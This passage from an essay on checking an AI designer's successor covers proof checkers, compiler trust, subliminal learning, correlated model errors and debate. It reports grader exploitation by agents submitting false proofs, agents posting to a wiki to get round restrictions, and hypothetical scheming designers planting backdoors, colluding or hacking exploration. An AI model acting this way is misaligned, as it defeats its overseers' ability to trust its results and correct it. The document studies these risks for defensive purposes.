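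The chain therefore relies on Level 1, the first checker. According to Kookamara, a website with documentation for Milawa, someone who trusts the first checker can trust the second because the first verified it, and so on up the chain. To justify trust in the first checker, Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate prover with a more expressive logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700 lines of core code follow that logic, and that the software underneath runs the code correctly on a model of an x86 processor. Milawa could not have proved all of this itself, because by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent.

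A successor that finds proofs faster or uses shorter ones could fit the same pattern, because its developers could keep the original standard of proof. The pattern does not cover a successor that adopts new axioms or has better judgement about questions nobody can settle by proof.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes extending the idea to programming languages that let a program change even the rules for how its own code runs. This ability makes it very hard to prove anything about the program in advance. If every such change had to come with a proof, people could prove properties that survive the changes. Amin suggests that advances in verification and language models make this approach worth revisiting for self-improving systems.

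### Replacing proof with tests

Schmidhuber's machine needs a proof that a rewrite will help, and for most changes to a real program nobody can supply one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on programming benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. It keeps an archive of working versions to build on.

Testing edits on benchmarks instead of proving them makes self-improvement practical but gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. The benchmarks measure programming skill, so an edit that removed a safeguard could pass as long as the score didn't fall. Developers could add safety tests, but those would have the same limits as any other tests of the successor.

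Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide even to self-improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's score and its potential to improve itself further, so the agent with the best score today may be a poor ancestor for later ones. Their alternative measure is inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Schmidhuber, a co-author, had originally wanted the machine to work out the long-term consequences of any change by proof before making it.

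### What developers can do from outside

Human developers do not have to reason in the designer's theory, T. If they believe that T is consistent, which they already rely on whenever they accept a proof in T, they can add this belief as an axiom, even though Löb's theorem prevents the designer from proving it within T. They can then prove step 2 for the code claim, just as a system that reasons in T₁ can prove it for T₀.

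They also need to supply it only once. Suppose the developers put the proof checker and the software that installs updates outside P, and make sure that no new program can run without going through them. The checker accepts a program only if it comes with a proof in T that the program never writes outside P. A program that passes can't alter the checker, so every later program has to pass the same check. If T is consistent, the checker is sound and the hardware behaves as the model describes, no program in any generation will write outside P. The theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next, because no generation has to prove that the next one's proofs can be trusted.

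This arrangement also helps when the successor is a neural network. Nobody can prove from a large network's weights that it will install only programs it has proved safe, but the checker makes such a proof unnecessary because the software around the network enforces step 1. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, which would run only programs with acceptable proofs, could enforce step 1 in hardware.

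The main drawback is that T has to stay fixed unless people decide to change it. A designer might propose a stronger theory, perhaps because it can't prove a useful successor safe in the old one. If the new theory only shortens proofs, the designer can supply a fidelity proof like Milawa's, and the existing checker can verify it. If the new theory adds an axiom that T cannot prove, the developers would have to judge for themselves whether the axiom is true. A scheming designer could propose an axiom that seems harmless but lets it "prove" that a dangerous program is safe.

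## How much does an independent re-derivation add?

Nobody can yet formally prove most of the training claim or the conduct claim. For those parts, developers can ask for a re-derivation, in which a second party, such as another company's model or a team of people, repeats the designer's work. If the two results conflict, at least one is wrong.

The second party can redo the argument, repeat the experiments or rebuild the successor. To redo the argument, it tries to prove or refute the safety claim with its own reasoning. This can expose a gap in the designer's logic, but both arguments may depend on the same faulty test results. Repeating the experiments with new prompts and new graders can show that those results were lucky or invented. To check that the delivered weights came from the recipe the designer published, the second party has to follow that recipe and build the successor again.

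### A compiler that corrupts its successors

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers for decades. A compiler is itself a program, so another compiler has to translate its source code into machine instructions. Engineers often use an older version of the same compiler for this, which means the older version builds its own successor.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how a compiler can pass on a hidden property. In its first example, which is harmless, a programmer adds support for `\v`, the code for the vertical tab character, by stating in the compiler's source code that `\v` means character number 11. Once that compiler is running, the programmer can delete the number and write that `\v` means `\v`. The running compiler already contains the number and puts it into the next version, so every later compiler has it even though it no longer appears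 in the source.

Thompson then used the same trick for an attack. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code. He compiled this version once, installed it and restored the original source. Every compiler later built from the clean source still contained the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code.

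An AI designer is in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. The code and training data it produces for its successor may look clean, but the successor can still inherit one of the designer's properties. If the same designer builds the successor again, it may pass on that property again.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developed a defence from an idea by Henry Spencer. Suppose a supplier delivers a compiler A and its source code s, and says that A came from compiling s with a compiler that was itself built from s. The recipient takes three steps:

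1. Compile s with an unrelated compiler T. Call the result B.
2. Compile s with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will differ from A, because T generates different machine instructions. But B is a translation of s, so it should behave exactly as s specifies, and so should the compiler that the supplier used. Given s as input, the two should therefore produce identical outputs, C and A. If the compiler that the supplier used had inserted Thompson's alterations, A would contain them and C would not, so C and A would not match.

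The method requires a compiler that gives the same output each time it translates the same input. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as it has no alteration that affects these steps. An attacker would have to corrupt T as well, and the recipient can choose T after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that contained a deliberate attack.

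A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so people still have to read s. The strength of the evidence also depends on how different T is. The developers of GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for rebuilding an operating system, compiled it on three versions of Linux and got identical results. Wheeler considers the added confidence limited, because all three builds used GCC and shared many other components.

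### Why training resists the same check

Developers can apply Wheeler's method directly to the software that trains and runs the successor, but the weights are harder to check. Two correct compilers must produce programs that behave alike because the programming language has fixed rules. Training has no such rules, so two runs that start from different random weights produce models that answer some questions differently, even if nobody has tampered with either. If developers retrain the successor from an unrelated starting point, they therefore can't expect the result to match the original bit for bit.

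Checkers could try to repeat the original training run exactly. They would need the same random numbers, the same order of data, and chips that round every calculation the same way. A match would show that the recipe produced the delivered weights, but if the data carried a hidden trait, the repeated run would reproduce that too.

Published recipes can also be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a set of small models released as having different random starting weights did not have them, and had to train two replacements. They could afford this for models with 160 million weights, but retraining a leading model costs far more, whereas compiling a program twice costs little.

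Developers therefore have to compare how the models behave rather than check whether they match bit for bit. They can train a second successor on the designer's data, starting from a different model, and look for traits that only one of the two successors has.

### Traits that pass through innocuous data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes shows the teacher's preference for cats.

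Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. According to Tang and colleagues, their explanation is that the two models' weights are arranged in the same way. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject then moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which affects its behaviour on other subjects.

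This matters if the designer writes training text for a successor that shares its base model. Reviewers could read all of the text and find nothing wrong. Developers could also train a model with an unrelated base on the same text, as an independent check like compiler T in Wheeler's method. If a trait appeared only in the successor that shared the designer's base, they would have reason to suspect a hidden signal. They would still have to read the text, because both models could learn a trait that it teaches openly.

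Later studies disagree about how well using a different base model blocks the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained models from two families, OLMo and Qwen, on each other's numbers and concluded that no preference passed between them. For example, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, compared with 2.0% before.

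Tang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments on smaller models and found that preferences passed between different models, though usually weakly. When the teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two bases had different random starts and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. But the largest increase in this group was 61 points, so changing the base does not reliably remove a trait.

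Using a different base helps even less with some training methods. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word, instead of on text the teacher had written. Students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage in picking up the teacher's preference, which passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites another exception, which is that traits can pass between models through ordinary text if it covers a broad range of subjects. Developers who want to use a different base as a test should therefore give the second model only the designer's text, not its probabilities, and not treat a clean result as conclusive.

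Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a lightweight form of training that freezes a model's weights and adds a small number of new ones. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait largely vanished if the instructions given to the student before the question differed from those used in training. This makes accidental transfer less worrying, but also means developers could miss a trait by testing with the wrong instructions.

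A newer method, the "weight lens", may make rebuilding unnecessary. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a way to identify a hidden trait from the weights of a single trained model. It worked for nearly every student model tested, including some whose traits did not show in the images they helped to generate. The traits were simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and nobody knows whether the method would find a tendency to deceive.

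### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

A second party adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Engineers have tested this with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. The method is most valuable if the programs fail independently, meaning that when one program fails on an input, the others are no more likely to fail on it.

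In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

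Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 shared failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

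About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification was to blame.

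Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The original paper acknowledged that the experiment covered only one small program and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. But the gain may be much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that its versions are independent enough.

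### Language models err together

Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for checking a highly capable designer, because the models best able to follow its argument may also share its errors.

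Panels of current models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

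Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people can disagree about such questions. This is less of a concern with mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers problems that a program could grade. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than the 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, the result shows that measuring checkers in pairs can underestimate how often all of them miss the same thing.

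### What a second pass is worth

Suppose each checker misses a fatal flaw 10% of the time. If the checkers are independent, two will both miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and ten will all miss it once in ten billion cases.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a false belief that all the checkers learned from the same textbooks. In 5% of cases, every checker misses the flaw. In the other 95%, each misses it independently with probability q. To keep each checker's overall rate at 10%, q must be 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The probability that n checkers all miss the flaw is then:

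m = 0.05 + 0.95 × qⁿ

For two checkers, m is about 5.3%. For ten it is 5.0%, because extra checkers can't reduce the part with a common cause.

Suppose also that, before any check, the developers think there is a 20% chance that the argument has a fatal flaw. For simplicity, assume that the checkers always pass a sound argument. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after every checker passes the argument is:

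0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

| Checkers that pass the argument | Chance of a flaw if they are independent | Chance of a flaw if half of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

A second checker is worth having because it roughly halves the remaining risk, even with the common cause. Eight more would barely reduce it further. If developers wrongly assumed the checkers were independent, they would underestimate the risk about fivefold with two checkers and by a far larger factor with ten.

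The common cause in this example gives the two checkers' misses a correlation of about 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always miss the same flaws. This is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 for the errors of the three models from different companies.

A scheming designer could make the outcome much worse than this. If it has copies of the checkers, it can test flawed arguments on them and submit one that they all accept. The checkers' 10% miss rate on ordinary flaws would then be a poor estimate of their chance of missing this one. The checkers don't need to share a weakness, as Kumar showed with the false proof that exploited a different bug in each of two Lean checkers. Developers should keep some checkers out of the designer's reach and, like Wheeler's recipient, choose which to use after the designer has committed to its argument.

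### Making checkers more independent

Using a checker from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within the same company (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. The most helpful auditors were those whose past errors differed most from the judge's.

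Developers can therefore choose checkers based on the errors they make rather than on who built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of models selected for differences in how they seemed to produce answers. When the models in each group voted and the majority answer was used, these groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was at most 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

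Adding weaker models makes the checkers' errors more varied. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than a vote that included both kinds (93.3% against 91.5%). A weak checker might also fail to understand the designer's argument.

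Using different methods is more promising, because a mistake in one may not affect another. One team could test the successor's behaviour while another examined its weights and a third retrained a smaller version on different data. For the code claim, two teams could each write the specification, and a proof tool could check whether the two are equivalent. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that caught faults in this way. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications, using three different languages, and Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax.

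The second party should also work without seeing the designer's argument, since a persuasive argument could lead it into the same error. But this gives up the main advantage of checking, that following an argument can be much easier than finding one. Without the argument, the second party may need to be about as capable as the designer. As a compromise, it could write its own list of ways the successor might fail before reading the argument, then check whether the designer dealt with each one.

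Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try the method again. Repeating an argument or a small experiment is now cheap too, but repeating a full training run is not. Developers will probably have to save full rebuilds for the most dangerous successors and use smaller ones for the rest, although a small rebuild could miss a trait that appears only at full size.

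Developers can measure how often any set of checkers all miss the same flaw by planting known flaws in otherwise sound arguments and counting how many get past every checker. If they plant 300 flaws and none gets past every checker, then by the 3/n rule they can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. That figure applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and a designer more capable than the developers may invent other kinds.

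Developers also don't have to decide by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safety review could make better use of a lone dissenter by investigating every objection, even if all the other checkers pass the argument. This would produce more false alarms. If ten independent checkers each object to 5% of sound arguments, about 40% of sound arguments will draw at least one mistaken objection, and someone has to be able to recognise the mistake.

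## What does cross-examination by other models catch?

An objection to a safety argument is useful only if someone can tell whether it is right. In cross-examination, the designer answers the objection, the objector replies, and they continue until the dispute depends only on a point that a judge can settle. The judge may be a person, or an older and weaker model that the developers trust. If the method works, the judge can reach the right verdict on an argument too hard for that judge to follow alone.

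### Questioning one prover, then two

Computer scientists have studied this idea since 1985 under the name *interactive proofs*. A powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*, which chooses its questions partly at random.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend always knows. If the colours match, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give the colour-blind person strong evidence of a difference they can't see.

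A single prover hears every question, so it can make up each answer as it goes. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier can't read the whole colouring in time, so it picks a border at random and asks for the colours on either side. A prover with no such colouring can answer "red and blue" every time.

It can't do this if the verifier questions two provers who have no way to communicate. The verifier asks the first for the colours on both sides of a random border, and asks the second for the colour of one of those two countries, also picked at random. The first prover's two colours must differ, and the second prover's answer must match the first's colour for that country. Because the second prover doesn't know which border the verifier picked, it has to answer from a fixed colouring of the whole map.

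If no valid colouring exists, the second prover's fixed colouring gives the same colour to both sides of at least one border. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier picks that border one time in 100. The first prover must then name two different colours, so its answer conflicts with the second prover's colouring on at least one of the two countries. The verifier has at least an even chance of asking the second prover about that country. The provers have at least a one in 200 chance of failing each round, and 600 rounds would catch them about 95% of the time.

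An efficient verifier questioning one prover can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the verifier can question two provers that cannot communicate with each other, it can check answers to any problem in NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is thought by most researchers to be larger. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are too long for the verifier to read.

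The guarantee holds even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so developers could question two copies of the same designer. It fails if the copies can communicate during questioning, and agents have created their own communication channels before. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

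### A debate about a training run

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second, equally capable model question the first. In a *debate*, two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal's central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

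A debate can narrow a dispute to one step that the judge can check, as with part of the training claim. The designer claims that running the delivered code on the delivered data for 1,048,576 steps, from agreed starting weights, produces the delivered weights. Suppose it altered the weights at step 700,000 to add a backdoor. The judge can run only one step of training, but the opponent, another model, has repeated the whole run and recorded the weights.

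| Move | Designer states the weights after step | Opponent's answer | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Right, so the error is later | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Wrong, so the error is earlier | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Right | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Wrong | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Right | 700,000 |

Each move halves the range, so 20 moves reduce 2^20 steps to one. Both sides now agree on the weights after step 699,999. The judge runs step 700,000, gets a different result from the designer's, and rules against the designer. Lying about the midpoints would not have helped the designer, because at some step its account has to change from correct weights to incorrect ones. If the designer had been honest and the opponent had lied, the judge would have found the disputed step correct.

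The judge does about a millionth of the work and doesn't have to trust either side. The opponent still has to repeat the training, so the debate doesn't reduce the total work. The repeated run must also match the original exactly, and Irving and colleagues point out that this kind of debate works only for processes without randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents later versions that can handle randomness. In these, the honest side needs only a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more.

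Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument, chosen by opponents who have an incentive to find the weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move was good but can count the score after two experts finish the game. Irving and colleagues also prove that with perfect debaters, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who reads only one side's argument can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

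Like any repeat of the training run, this debate would expose a false record but not a trait hidden in the data. The debaters have to argue about the data or the conduct claim in ordinary language, and the judge must be able to decide the last point they dispute. Suppose the opponent finds a message in which the successor told an operator that a test had passed. The logs can show that the test failed, but not whether the successor knew it had.

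Irving and colleagues also worry about human judges, because people tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. Another worry is that training could cycle between honesty and lying. If both debaters become honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them could then start lying again and win.

### Flaws that neither side can find

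In the debate about the training run, the opponent always knew which half to dispute. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about physics problems, and found that the opponent often doesn't know which part to dispute. They explained in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument so large that neither side can find the fatal error in it. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

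One of their examples, slightly adapted, uses factoring. A quick test can show that a 2,048-bit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime because it has no prime factor up to some number X, and none between X and the number's square root. The opponent knows one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number, which is too hard for either side. If the opponent guesses which range contains a factor, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and the opponent has to guess again, up to about a thousand times. After one wrong guess, the debate is about a range that contains no prime factor, as the dishonest debater claims.

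Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain why the flaw is hard to find. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could not tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is. It starts with the conclusion it has to defend and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the conclusion is true, and about 50% likely to be true if the conclusion is false. It then supports that claim in the same way, and keeps going. If the conclusion is false, the debater soon has a set of plausible claims, some of them false, that together support it.

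The judge hears much the same thing whether or not the argument is sound. One side says that every step is very likely correct, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. Any step the judge picks will almost certainly be fine. Honest arguments were also long. In two of the physics examples, the debaters had listed about 30 claims before writing out half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

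Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would defeat it. Random checks of a large argument would probably miss a single fatal flaw but are likely to find at least one of a hundred. Developers could therefore require the designer to support its conclusion with several separate arguments instead of one long chain in which every step has to be right.

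### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. One debater, the *prover*, still breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, rather than identify the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

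In simplified form, this works like a bet. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. At those odds, a prover who bets that a claim is true gains 10 points if it is and loses 90 if it isn't. Since the prover can't tell the claims apart, its expected gain is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

The prover can't profit from its obfuscated argument, and the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, every bet at 90% earns the prover 10 points. The estimator then does better by raising its estimates towards 100%, so a sound argument can still win.

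Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest play is the best strategy in their version of debate, even when the two sides have similar computing power. Their proof assumes stability, meaning that an argument should not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*). A chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all be right is unstable. If the estimator lowers its confidence in each step from 100% to 99.9%, its confidence in the conclusion falls to about 37%.

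Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the method needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. When an argument is unstable, the debate returns no answer, and developers can refuse the design, as they would if a proof were missing. They may then refuse many sound designs, because a designer's real reasons may form a long, unstable chain. Barnes, replying to them, praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more interested in experiments on whether such methods work in practice.

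### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), who work at or with the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. They imagine a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the system through debate and keep training it while it works. They also run several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

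The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The main threat to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out, which they call a major gap.

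The second claim requires both judges without systematic errors and a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but a bias they all share will not. People also can't judge every debate, so a model trained to imitate them would judge most of them. Buhl and colleagues point out that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. Irving has warned that shared bias is a particular danger when AI does safety research, since "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

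The third claim depends on continued training. If the system starts to behave differently in use, debates about its new behaviour should correct it, as long as the system has not already done serious damage.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the system takes 1,000 actions between resets, and at most 1% of those can be bad. It can then take only about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage. But if one bad action is enough, a 1% error rate doesn't protect against disaster. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in such high-stakes settings.

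Approving a successor could be one of those settings, since a single wrong approval could release a dangerous system. This kind of case is therefore better suited to the designer's everyday research than to the final decision about its successor. Even for everyday research, Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong version of the argument with current techniques.

### Experiments with weaker judges

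In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, the judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters competed to influence its answer by choosing those pixels. The debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later experiments used language. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two models read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could not see the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

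In those debates, the debaters knew something that the judge did not, and a short quotation could often settle the question. Buhl and colleagues note that several studies found such gains, but that the gains had not carried over to tasks where the judge had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters. This is a problem for developers, who may have the successor's code, data and weights but be unable to understand them.

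*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one, with intermediate models between them if that helps. It rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 10 points out of every 11. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was about 52% in debates but only 10% in a game where the overseer had to find a backdoor in code. Both rates fell further as the gap grew.

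Models can also question the successor itself instead of the designer's argument that it is safe. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and had Claude-based agents interview and examine it to find the goal. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Once a hidden goal is found, people can test for it specifically. But an auditor that usually misses hidden goals provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. The model in that experiment also wasn't trying to outwit auditors more capable than people.

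### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

In these experiments, researchers told each model whether to argue, judge or investigate. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Google DeepMind, 2026) shows what agents did when nobody had asked them to check each other. The researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

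One hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each part of an experiment with 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, ranging from simple exercises to open questions. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit, but only the grading program enforced this rule.

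In about an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems. One agent then discovered a weakness in the grading program that let it pass off a false proof as real. The weakness was in software built around Lean, not in Lean's own kernel. The false proof went into the library, where other agents found it and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

About 9% of the agents used the exploit without hesitation, and another 5% refused at first and then gave in. About 24% objected, and the other 62% never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

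The agents that gave in had seen others cheat without punishment, and one of them concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. The rules of the exercise also put honest agents at a disadvantage. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that submitted a false proof.

Some of the objectors worked much as a human reviewer would. One examined the library, realised that the proofs contained no mathematics, and told three other agents. Another built a test that confirmed the weakness, chose not to exploit it, posted a public warning and reported the bug. Several went on strike or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters, and some proposed technical fixes.

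None of this stopped the cheating. The agents' complaints were correct and easy to confirm, but the agents sent them to a feedback channel that they believed led to the organisers, and nobody read it until the run was over. As Clark explains, the agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

In the study, about a quarter of the copies of one model objected without being told to, which gives some reason to think that copies can check each other. But most noticed nothing, because they had their own work to do. According to The Next Web, the pattern recurred in independent runs. Developers who want a model to review a safety argument should therefore make that its only job. The researchers argued against cutting off communication, because the library that spread the false proofs also let other agents discover them.

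### When the jury belongs to the cheaters

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, appeared on 4 December and gave agents the enforcement tools that the first group had lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, mostly with newer Gemini 4 models, and ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. Without the tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

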